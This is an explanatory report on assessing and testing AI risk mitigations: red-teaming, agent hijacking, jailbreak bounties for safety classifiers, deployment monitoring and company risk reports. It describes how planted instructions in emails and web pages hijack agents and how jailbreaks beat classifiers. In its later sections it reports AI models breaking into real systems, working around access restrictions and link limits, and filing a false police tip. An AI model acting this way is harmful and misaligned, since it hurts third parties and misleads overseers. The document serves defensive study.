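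This reply supports making estimates explicit, but explicit estimates can still be inaccurate. A dollar figure in an official document may also persuade people more than it should, especially those who read only the summary. Developers can reduce that danger by publishing the range, the assumptions and how much the result changes when each assumption does.

Some decisions also depend on only part of the estimate. In the criminal example, suppose one mitigation would halve the success rate of phishing emails and another would stop one in ten malware installations. The first would prevent five times as much harm whether there were 50 criminal groups or 5,000. Jackson and colleagues therefore value agreement between risk models on the ranking of mitigations, even when the models disagree about the total damage. They report an emerging consensus that the field needs several models with different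 assumptions instead of one. But the ranking isn't enough to decide whether either mitigation is worth its cost, because that depends on the number of groups.

How good the evidence must be also depends on the decision. A rough estimate may be enough to choose which mitigation to try first. To show that a system stays below a risk threshold, a developer should use cautious assumptions and an upper estimate of the risk, since a model that omits some scenarios will make the system look safer than it is. Raman and colleagues recommend margins of safety because estimates for rare or novel catastrophes may span a very broad range. They argue for setting "good, not perfect" thresholds rather than waiting for better data.

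### When a qualitative rating is enough

A rating such as "high" or "low" is enough when every plausible number would lead to the same decision. The retailer with the $50 refund limit would be right not to buy a $3,000 check even if the losses were five times its estimate. Similarly, a developer may not need to calculate the expected harm from a biological weapon before adopting a cheap safeguard that clearly helps.

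Qualitative assessment can also be better for harms that are hard to count. If an agent discriminates against some housing applicants, an assessor could estimate how many it unfairly turned away, but putting a price on each case could hide what was wrong with it. A description of who suffered and whether they could appeal may be more useful. Raman and colleagues recommend using qualitative assessment to supplement numerical estimates.

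Words such as "high" still need definitions, because one assessor may use "high" for a yearly chance of one in ten and another for one in 1,000. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) offers a compromise in which assessors place likelihood and severity in broad bands that span orders of magnitude. Assessors must then commit to a numerical range, but they don't have to choose between 3% and 4%.

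A rating is not enough when the estimate is close to the limit. The law firm's risk model gives an estimate of about five misdirected documents a year without the approval rule, against a limit of one. Even if that estimate were four times too high, the firm would still be over its limit, so a rating of "high" is enough for the partners to decide that they need a mitigation. If approvers caught three errors in four, the estimate would fall to about 1.2 a year. If that figure were only 25% too high, the firm would be within its limit, so the partners would need a more accurate estimate to decide whether the rule was enough.

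## Adversarial tests of whether mitigations work

The law firm's partners still need to find out whether their approval rule is enough. Without the rule they expect 4.8 misdirected documents a year, against a limit of one, so the approvers have to catch at least 79% of the assistant's errors. The partners can estimate the approvers' catch rate by slipping misaddressed drafts into the approval queue. Twenty drafts would be too few, because if the approvers caught 16, the 95% confidence interval for their true catch rate would run from 56% to 94%. If they caught 90 out of 100, the interval would be about 82% to 95%, and the rule would probably be good enough, provided the test drafts were as hard to spot as real errors.

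This works for the assistant's accidental mistakes because they aren't designed to get past the approvers, but somebody trying to steal client documents would design an attack to do that. Testers have to attack a mitigation themselves to find out whether it works against that person.

### Setting up the test

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, published a procedure in 2025 for evaluating the safeguards that stop people from misusing a model. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* has five steps for developers:

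1. State what the safeguards must achieve, preferably naming the attackers and any assumptions. A usage policy that forbids cyberattacks, for example, becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from carrying out cyberattacks with the model.
2. List the safeguards. Some block harmful answers, some keep dangerous people from getting access at all, and some keep the other safeguards effective over time.
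3. Gather evidence of how well they work, for example from red-teaming, tests on existing datasets and automated attacks. Third parties should produce some of this evidence or review it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because people keep finding new attacks.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and write down the reasons so that outsiders can criticise them.

The law firm could use much the same procedure for hostile emails with hidden instructions to forward files. Its requirement might be that no outsider can obtain a client document by emailing the assistant. The threat is an opposing party who can send plenty of emails but has no access to the firm's systems. The firm could hire two specialists, give them the same access as that opponent and pay them a bonus for every document they extract. The partners should set the pass criterion beforehand, which might be that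 no document gets out in two weeks. They should also count how many ordinary emails the assistant wrongly holds up, since an assistant that refused to open any email would also pass.

A developer can follow all five of UK AISI's steps and still set itself an easy requirement. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, says there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work. It recommends that developers publish results on shared benchmarks, along with the rate at which their safeguards block harmless requests. It also recommends that they report separately on each major way of offering a model, because the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms. An adopter that buys access through a reseller can't assume the published results apply to the safeguards it gets.

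### Hijacking an agent

The law firm is worried about an attack that security researchers call agent hijacking, or indirect prompt injection. An attacker plants instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows them instead of doing what its user wanted.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested how well agents resist hijacking. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes experiments with AgentDojo, an open-source set of simulated workplaces, travel bookings, chat channels and bank accounts. While doing a legitimate task in each scenario, the agent comes across planted instructions to do something harmful. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the harmful task. The agents ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which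 was among the best models at resisting such attacks, so the mitigation under test was the model's own resistance.

The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and UK AISI then had red teamers develop new attacks against this model. They developed the attacks on a random sample of the workplace tasks and tested them on a different sample, so they couldn't do well just by tuning an attack to tasks they had seen. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so a real attacker might not need to know much about the agent's setting.

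Both tests used the same model. If an opponent sent the law firm's assistant 50 hostile emails a month, an 11% success rate would mean five or six hijackings and an 81% rate would mean about 40. A firm that had tested only with the old attacks would have underestimated the number of hijackings by a factor of about seven.

CAISI also examined five harmful tasks separately, ranging from sending an innocuous email to a stranger to stealing the user's largest files and demanding a ransom. The average attack success rate was 57%, but rates varied widely between tasks. File theft with a ransom demand had a low success rate, though it would do far more damage than the innocuous email. Getting the agent to run a malicious program had a high success rate and would also be highly damaging. Because each task makes up a fifth of the average, a mitigation that stopped only the innocuous email could lower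 the average by up to 20 percentage points while barely reducing the risk.

Most such tests count a single attempt. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the rate would have risen to almost 100%. Repetition therefore seems to have helped a lot with some tasks and hardly at all with others, which is another reason to look at the tasks separately.

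The model in these results is now two years old. About a year after the first experiments, CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reported on a much larger public test, in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. Every model failed at least once, but failure rates varied widely, and the more capable models weren't consistently more secure. An adopter therefore can't use a model's general ability to predict how well it will resist hijacking.

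In the competition, attacks that worked on the more secure models often worked on the less secure ones too, but the reverse was not true. Testers therefore have reason to be careful about reusing attacks. If the law firm tests a secure agent with attacks collected from a weaker one, the attacks will probably fail, and that shouldn't reassure the firm much.

### A developer's test of its classifiers

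Anthropic's classifiers have had some of the most extensive public testing of any AI mitigation. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) reasoned that an amateur trying to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon would need reliable, detailed answers to the great majority of their questions. They therefore required the classifiers to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get past the safeguards on nearly every question in a dangerous subject. A system could meet this requirement even if it occasionally gave a harmful answer.

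According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025), Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. To succeed, a participant had to get answers to ten forbidden questions with at least half the detail that an unrestricted model would give. Over two months, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded. One report looked like a success, but the researchers traced it to an error in the surrounding software. Auditors would probably treat that error as a failure of the control's operation, not its design.

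The prototype passed the test but was impractical, because it refused too many harmless requests. Anthropic then built a cheaper version of the classifiers that refused fewer requests, and tested it with 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts. 86% of the prompts succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them, an efficacy of about 95% (1 − 4.4/86). In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which could have been due to chance. They also increased the computing cost by 23.7%.

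Anthropic next let the public attack a guarded model for a week in February 2025, this time with eight questions about chemical weapons. The model's safeguards held for the first five days. Over the last two days, four participants got detailed answers to all eight questions, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak.

Even in more than 300,000 chats, one universal jailbreak is enough to fail the requirement, because anyone who learns the method can use it. However, the demonstration made attacks easier in two ways. An automatic grader told attackers immediately whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real criminal would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in normal use it could have investigated suspicious users and fixed weaknesses as they appeared.

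*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared several newer designs with the earlier kind. It counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", defined as attacks that got more than five of eight dangerous questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Computing cost |
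|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 19 | Baseline |
| One classifier that reads questions and answers together | 226,000 | 2 | 9 | About 50% above the baseline |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 9 | 5.4 times lower than the single classifier |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 5 | Over 40 times lower than the single classifier |

The final version looks nearly four times as secure as the earlier classifiers, but the counts are small. At the earlier classifiers' rate, testers would find about 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries on average, and they would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The classifiers also protected different models across the tests, and the later tests used different questions and rewards. The evidence that the final version uses much less compute is stronger than the evidence that it is more secure.

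Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage version in the paid tests either, but Cunningham and colleagues report that experts working outside the bounty programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. Relying only on the bounty's 569,000 queries could have led Anthropic to conclude wrongly that no universal jailbreak existed.

Attacks that get past the classifiers can also make a model less useful. One attack cut Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74% to 32%, and another cut it to 49%. This is a good reason to grade the detail of the answers instead of just counting refusals. But Cunningham and colleagues expect that attackers could find methods that reduce the model's abilities less.

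The final version also refuses fewer harmless requests. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a rate of 0.05% over a month of real traffic. Even so, most of the people it refuses are likely to be innocent. Suppose that 100 of every 10 million conversations are dangerous and that the classifiers stop 95 of them. They would also refuse about 5,000 harmless ones, so 98% of refusals would be mistakes. Accepting these mistakes may well be justified to prevent mass deaths, but they probably affect mostly chemists and biologists, which an average over all users doesn't show. GovAI's report suggests giving vetted researchers less restricted access in exchange for more oversight.

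### How much a clean result proves

Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to defeat a mitigation and all of them fail. If the mitigation let through 1% of attempts, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. At the 95% confidence level, the testers can therefore rule out failure rates above about 1%, but not lower ones. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives the same answer. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this shortcut for drug trials in which nobody has a particular side effect, and also recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for that side effect.

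A mitigation that fails 1% of the time protects poorly against an attacker who can keep trying. As with the refund check, 100 independent attempts would give the attacker about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To keep that chance below 5%, the mitigation would have to let through no more than about one attempt in 2,000, and testers would need roughly 5,800 attempts without a success to show that it met that limit.

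Both calculations assume that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, which isn't true when an adversary learns from earlier attempts. The 1% limit applies to attacks like the ones the testers tried, but an attacker can look for a different kind. CAISI's red teamers did this and raised the success rate from 11% to 81%.

Testers may also have less evidence than they think. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a large collection of successful attacks may be one attack repeated many times, and that training agents on more attacks left them easier to hijack. Failed attacks can be repetitive too. If the 300 attempts were ten attacks repeated 30 times each, and every repetition was bound to give the same result, the testers would have ten independent results and could rule out only failure rates above 26%.

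The 63% figure can be too low or too high. If an attacker's first attempt has a 1% chance of success, and the attacker learns enough from each failure to add one percentage point to the next attempt, the chance of succeeding within 20 attempts is about 90%, compared with 18% for an attacker who learns nothing. But an attacker who keeps sending the same message might never succeed, and a provider might close the account after the tenth try.

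A perfect score on a benchmark needs the same scrutiny. EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* reported in October 2026 on a safeguard for agents that pass work to one another. No attack in the benchmark succeeded, but on a separate benchmark the agents completed 3.2 percentage points fewer tasks than with safeguards on each agent individually. Before relying on the 0%, an adopter should ask how many distinct attacks the researchers tried and whether anyone had designed them to defeat this safeguard.

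Since success rates depend heavily on who is attacking, some testers measure how much effort an attack takes. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the attempts. A richer or more patient attacker could still succeed against those two. But a price is easier to relate to a real threat than a percentage, because most people can judge whether a criminal would spend $300.

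### From a test result to residual risk

A reliable measure of effort still has to be converted into a measure of risk, and *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a hypothetical developer could do this. Safety cases are already common in aviation and nuclear power, as *Safety cases for frontier AI* explains. This one concerns a model that could help an amateur cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards, so the developer can't argue that the model is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities.

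First, experts write requests that represent the help an amateur would need. Testers then try to get the guarded model to fulfil them, and the developer records how long that takes. The developer adds time for obstacles it tests separately, such as having to open a new account after a ban. It then puts the total into a risk model like the one for the criminal groups, except that the chance of success depends on how long people are willing to keep trying. Safeguards reduce that chance by using up some of that time, so this model replaces the fixed efficacy in the residual-risk formula with a delay.

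As an invented example, suppose that ten amateurs a year make a serious attempt and each success would do $100 million of damage. Half of them give up after four weeks and half after twelve. Testers find that getting around the safeguards adds eight weeks to the time it takes to get four weeks' worth of help from the model. Someone with twelve weeks therefore does only as well as they would have done in four weeks with an unguarded model. For simplicity, the example assumes that someone with only four weeks fails.

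| Situation | Chance of success in 4 weeks | Chance of success in 12 weeks | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 0% | 1% | $5 million |
| Model without safeguards | 2% | 10% | $60 million |
| Model with safeguards | 0% | 2% | $10 million |

The model adds $55 million of expected harm a year without safeguards and $5 million with them. If the developer's limit for added harm is $8 million, the developer can release the model with safeguards. But if someone publishes a universal jailbreak that anybody can copy, the extra eight weeks disappear and the added harm rises towards $55 million.

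Clymer and colleagues propose that the developer keep testing after release and correct the system within a month if the estimated risk is heading for the limit. They simulated a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards using example figures. The risk took three months to exceed the limit because amateurs would still need time to carry out their plans. A month was therefore fast enough in the simulation, though it would be too slow for an attack that takes a weekend.

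The test results support only part of this argument. The developer also has to show that the testers' requests resemble those of real attackers, and that the testers are at least as skilled as the amateurs, are well paid for success and own no shares in the company. The safeguards tested must be no stronger than the ones in use, and the developer must use evidence from deployment to show that the ones in use keep running. The example supports several of these claims with expert judgement alone.

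Clymer and colleagues call their risk model a toy with highly uncertain parameters. It also covers only people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend, so a developer that completed the safety case would have shown nothing about a well-funded group. A critic can still use it to see which assumption matters. In the invented example, if the testers were slow and a real amateur needed two extra weeks instead of eight, the developer could no longer assume that it was within the limit.

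### Harms the mitigation was not built for

Before making any claim about its safeguards, the developer in the example has to claim that its model could push risk above the limit only in the way the safeguards address. The evidence for this is an expert assessment of what the model can do, since red-teaming the safeguards can't establish it. That assessment is part of deciding which risks need mitigation.

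CAISI found that AgentDojo's original scenarios did not cover some serious harms, so it added tasks in which planted instructions told the agent to run a stranger's program, send out large amounts of the user's data, or email fraudulent links to the user's contacts. The agent frequently followed these instructions.

Anthropic's classifiers screen for information about weapons. Red-teaming them doesn't show whether an agent built on the same model will refuse a customer's legitimate refund or delete a company's files, because nothing in those conversations would look like a request for a weapon. A provider therefore can't cite thousands of hours of this red-teaming as evidence that its agent handles refunds correctly.

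The law firm could easily make this mistake with its own approval rule. Suppose the approvers catch 90 of the 100 misaddressed drafts, and the hired specialists fail to extract a single document. Both results concern only outgoing mail. The assistant also manages the partners' calendars, and if it deletes the entry for a court deadline, no approver sees the change because no message goes out. To find out whether that risk needs a mitigation, the partners would need to return to their risk register and estimate how often the assistant changes entries it shouldn't and how badly a missed deadline would harm a client.

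## Evidence from deployment that mitigations are in place and running

Suppose the law firm's approvers catch 90 of the 100 misaddressed drafts in the March test. In June the assistant's provider releases a phone app that sends messages straight to the mail server, bypassing the approval queue. The approvers still catch 90% of the errors they see, so repeating the March test would not reveal the problem. But if 300 of the firm's 2,000 monthly messages now go out through the app, coverage has fallen to 85%. If errors are as common in those messages as in the rest, the firm should expect 1.1 misdirected documents a year instead of 0.5, above its limit of one.

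Looking at the system in use is the only way to learn whether a tested mitigation is switched on, whether it covers every route, whether it still works after an update, and whether anyone notices when it stops working. Coverage is easy to check when people must approve each email an agent sends. If the mail server sent 2,000 messages and the approvers handled 1,700, then 300 went out without approval.

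An agent's behaviour may also shift after launch as its users, surroundings and objectives change, according to *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), which summarises a workshop of more than 40 experts. The paper recommends trials in realistic settings and continued monitoring alongside benchmarks.

### Sources of evidence and their blind spots

| Source | What an organisation can learn from it | Blind spot |
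|---|---|---|
| Configuration check | Whether the mitigation is on in the places checked | Routes nobody listed, and settings that change the next day |
| Logs | How often the mitigation ran and what it stopped | Anything the system did not record |
| Sampled review | How the agent and the mitigation behave in ordinary cases | Rare events, and activity outside the pool that reviewers sample |
| Incident reports | Kinds of failure that nobody predicted | Harms that nobody noticed or reported |
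| Field trial | How people and the agent work together in a real setting | Rare harms, absent attackers and later changes |

Sampling finds rare events less often than people tend to expect. If five transcripts in a large collection contain serious misuse and reviewers read a random 1% of the collection, they have about a 5% chance of seeing any of them.

How useful a log is depends on what engineers chose to record. Tabassi and colleagues want audit trails to include the alternatives an agent considered and its reasons, as well as its actions. They leave open how much to log and how to present it without overwhelming the people who read it.

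Human reviewers can also dismiss correct warnings. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes automated monitors that flagged flawed training environments, the simulated tasks a model practises on. Reviewers dismissed some flags as false positives, and the flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

### Eleven months without the classifiers

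Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, disclosed a much larger coverage failure, in the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic first released a model with these protections in May 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from then until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on any traffic through the company's human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and judge their answers.

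Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges, an average of about 2,700 each. The vast majority could hold open-ended conversations with a model, not just rate a fixed set of answers. Outside vendors vetted them, and Anthropic admits that many vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers it worries about. It also says that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got hired at one of the vendors, and that a job as a red-teamer would have been enough.

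The cause was a software flag, meant only for internal use, that disabled both the blocking and the logging. The system kept no record of suspicious messages and sent none of them to reviewers, so staff could find a dangerous conversation later only by going back to the raw transcripts. Anyone who checked these platforms for alarms would have found none, and could have taken their absence as a sign that the platforms were safe.

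A routine comparison of alarms with traffic would probably have exposed the gap early on, because there were no alarms and a working classifier would have raised some by mistake. Anthropic's newest version wrongly refuses about 0.05% of harmless requests in ordinary use. At that rate, 133 million exchanges would have produced about 66,500 mistaken refusals. Older versions and contractors' conversations may have had a different rate, but even a hundredth of it would have meant hundreds of false alarms. Some contractors were also red-teamers who asked dangerous questions on purpose, so there should have been correct alarms too.

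The failure was in the classifiers' coverage, which was zero on this route, not in their efficacy. Anthropic could have doubled the hours of red-teaming and still missed the gap, because the testers were attacking systems on which the classifiers were running. The risk assessment had also failed. Anthropic's first risk report, in February 2026, "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and people are unlikely to check coverage on a route that the risk assessment omits.

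A weak classifier needs retraining, while a wrong setting only needs changing. But changing the setting won't fix other forgotten routes. To find those, the company needs a complete list of the ways people can reach its models.

Even a small unprotected route can matter a great deal if attackers seek it out. Anthropic therefore revised its February estimate of the risk from its models' possible help with chemical and biological weapons, raising it from very low to low. It had found no clear misuse, but the original estimate assumed protection that one group of users never encountered. Anthropic also concluded that there was an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". This seems right, because a list that omitted one route for eleven months was probably incomplete in other respects.

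The same platforms had a second problem, which Anthropic learned of from an outsider's tip in April 2026. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets software use a model directly, and had used models outside their assigned work. One was Claude Mythos Preview, among the company's most capable models, which they could reach for roughly two weeks with no blocking biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, but the access had been open for several weeks. It reports that nobody took model weights or reached customer data.

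### Searching for misuse afterwards

To find out whether anyone had used the classifier gap to do harm, Anthropic then ran Claude Sonnet 5 over every message people sent during the affected period, with instructions to flag harmful biological content. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming exercises, leaving 62 transcripts.

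Staff read all 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use, meaning the information could be used for good or harm. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

The search was far better than a small random sample because it used a model to check every human message. It was weakest on the red-teaming transcripts, which matter a great deal because Anthropic had identified a red-teaming job as a way in for an attacker, who would then have an excuse for asking dangerous questions. Only 30 of the 378 transcripts were read. None showed misuse, but at the 95% confidence level, as many as about 34 of the 378 could still contain it. Reading the other 348 at ten minutes each would take one person about a week and a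 half, a small effort compared with the harm in question.

How much the model missed also matters. Suppose the chance that somebody had misused the platforms was 5% before the search. A clean result lowers it to about 1% if the whole search had an 80% chance of catching misuse, but only to about 4% if it had a 20% chance. Anthropic could estimate the catch rate by planting known examples of misuse among the transcripts, much as the law firm plants misaddressed drafts. Some examples should be subtle, since an attacker might get harmful content through a series of innocent-looking questions.

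A search can also miss incidents because it leaves out relevant transcripts. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while assembling material for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January.

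Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding all four again is reassuring, but four is a small number, and a search that caught only half of such incidents would still catch all four about 6% of the time. Staff also already knew what these four looked like.

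An ordinary test would almost certainly have missed the break-ins found in the records. There were three in 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000, so a tester who ran the model 1,000 times would have only about a 2% chance of seeing even one.

In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) objects to Anthropic's argument that its monitoring would reveal seriously misbehaving models. Anthropic had not noticed the unintended internet access or the break-ins until events at OpenAI prompted a retrospective review. The objection is fair for evaluations, which Anthropic concedes its monitoring effort had missed, especially those run by outside partners. It generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the fact.

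### Tests that need their own risk assessment

All four break-ins happened while an outside partner was testing what Claude could do. The testers had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. The model ran without its cyber safeguards, as is standard in such tests, so that they wouldn't hide its full ability. Anthropic acknowledges that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

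UK AISI had a similar problem without any configuration error. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a UK AISI challenge in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute deliberately allowed internet access, its standard practice at the time, and the model's cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

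That is 21% of the runs, compared with one in 47,000 in Anthropic's first search. The two figures are not directly comparable, because an unsanctioned action need not be a break-in and the tasks and models differed. Neither figure measures how often Claude misbehaves in general, and a tester planning a new experiment could not safely assume the lower rate.

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed a further set of cases from its evaluations and its own internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four categories:

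- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool it uses to fetch web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. The company judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour significantly less severe than the earlier break-ins. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) describes one case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide. The model falsely wrote that it recalled seeing someone in the area who matched the description.

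Testing how well an agent fills in forms can harm people who never agreed to take part if the agent can submit the forms on live websites. A false tip to the police, for example, could waste a detective's afternoon or direct suspicion at an innocent person. Before running such a test, the testers need to assess the same risks as an organisation about to adopt an agent: what the agent could do by mistake, how often it will have the chance, who would suffer and whether anyone could undo the damage. A test can be riskier than ordinary use, because testers often remove safeguards and may repeat a task thousands of times.

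Anthropic now asks partners that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify before every evaluation that the test environment is sealed, and to first have the model try to escape from it under close supervision. It also asks them to confirm that the task is solvable, because an agent with an impossible task often looks for other ways to finish it. Partners should state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment that may turn out to be false. A monitor should watch each run and stop it if the model goes out of bounds.

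*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations after the October cases. This protects outsiders but makes the evaluations less realistic. An agent that behaves well on a copy of a police website may encounter something on the real internet that nobody thought to copy. Tabassi and colleagues suggest controlled pilots and monitored trials, which keep some of the realism while giving staff a chance to step in.

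### The European Commission's inquiries

The summer's break-ins also raised the question of whether the law requires developers to assess the risks of their own tests. The European Commission is looking into the Anthropic incidents and one at OpenAI, whose models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models.

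The Commission had not opened formal proceedings by 6 December 2026. A spokesperson said it was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that proceedings could begin in December or slip to January. The Commission could fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales for breaching the AI Act.

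Whether the Act applies is disputed. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Lawyers who doubt the Commission's case point out that both companies' incidents happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

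Much depends on whether a test's purpose or its effects should decide its legal status. *EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny*, an article about medical AI, suggests that technical checks unrelated to a system's clinical purpose may remain part of development. By analogy, a hacking test meant to stay inside a simulation looks like exempt research. The owners of the hacked systems could reply that their computers were real, whatever the testers intended. If the companies' reading prevails, the Act would apply to a released model with its safeguards on but not to an earlier test of the same model with them off, even though the test may endanger outsiders more.

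### What a clean record is worth

Few organisations have hundreds of millions of transcripts to search. Most will judge their mitigations by whether anything has gone wrong, which is weak evidence when failures are rare. Without its approval rule, the law firm would expect 4.8 misdirected documents a year, or 1.2 a quarter. If errors happen independently, it would still have a 30% chance of a quarter with none. If recipients also report only half of the errors, the approval step could be off for a whole quarter and the partners would have a 55% chance of receiving no reports.

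For biological weapons, a period without known attacks is even weaker evidence that a mitigation works. Someone who obtained dangerous instructions from a contractor account might need months or years to use them, and might fail for other reasons. If an attack did occur, the police might not connect it with an AI model. When no attacks are known, the mitigation may therefore have worked, gone untested, or failed without anyone noticing.

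Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes cases of misuse from December 2025 to August 2026 that the company stopped. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) recounts one case, in which the company's systems blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that aimed to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The case is evidence that a safeguard was running where and when the request was made. It doesn't show how many similar requests got through, because the report can only include cases that the company detected. Anthropic also chose the cases because they were notable and new, so readers can't use them to estimate how common misuse is.

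Companies have some good reasons to leave details out of their disclosures. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations in its October account at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Companies also have reasons to publish. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own transcripts in July, and Anthropic says it disclosed the classifier gap partly so that other developers would check for the same fault. The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards, but that doesn't mean the rivals' safeguards were running everywhere. A company that never searches has nothing to disclose, so ranking developers by their published incidents would penalise those that look hardest.

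Outsiders need totals as well as examples, and totals are harder to get. In September 2026 the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) wrote to Anthropic that its answers about the July incidents were insufficient. The company had not released the logs the US congressman had asked for, or addressed his question about how many times in the past year a model it was using internally had acted outside its authorised container.

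## Company risk reports and the outside reviews of them

Since February 2026 Anthropic has published risk reports, in which it argues for a rating such as "low" or "very low" for each of several catastrophes its models might cause. To reach a rating, the company judges what its models could do and whether its mitigations would stop them. It combines these judgments in a single argument, so a reader has to separate them to see how much the rating depends on each.

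### Why Anthropic replaced fixed triggers with reports

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The early versions set a fixed package of mitigations for each capability threshold, such as the ASL-3 protections that Anthropic activated for Claude Opus 4. If the company couldn't put the package in place in time, it would pause development and deployment. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, gives Williams and Freund's own views and explains what changed on 24 February 2026.

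Anthropic still commits to some mitigations regardless of what its rivals do, including at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. But it now lists stronger measures, such as security that could stop a hostile state from stealing a model, as recommendations for the industry. It will adopt these measures only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. It also removed language implying that it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable.

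In exchange, Anthropic publishes a roadmap of non-binding safety goals and, every three to six months, a risk report. Each report covers all its public models and any internal models that could add significantly to the risk. The company also has to explain why it decided to go ahead.

Anthropic gave two main reasons for the change. The first was that the level of risk depends on every leading developer. If Anthropic slowed down alone, less responsible companies could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The second was that crossing a threshold could have meant very costly mitigations or a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed one. For example, if a test result is ambiguous and a crossing would delay a release by six months, the staff interpreting the result know that one reading would cost their employer six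 months of sales of that model.

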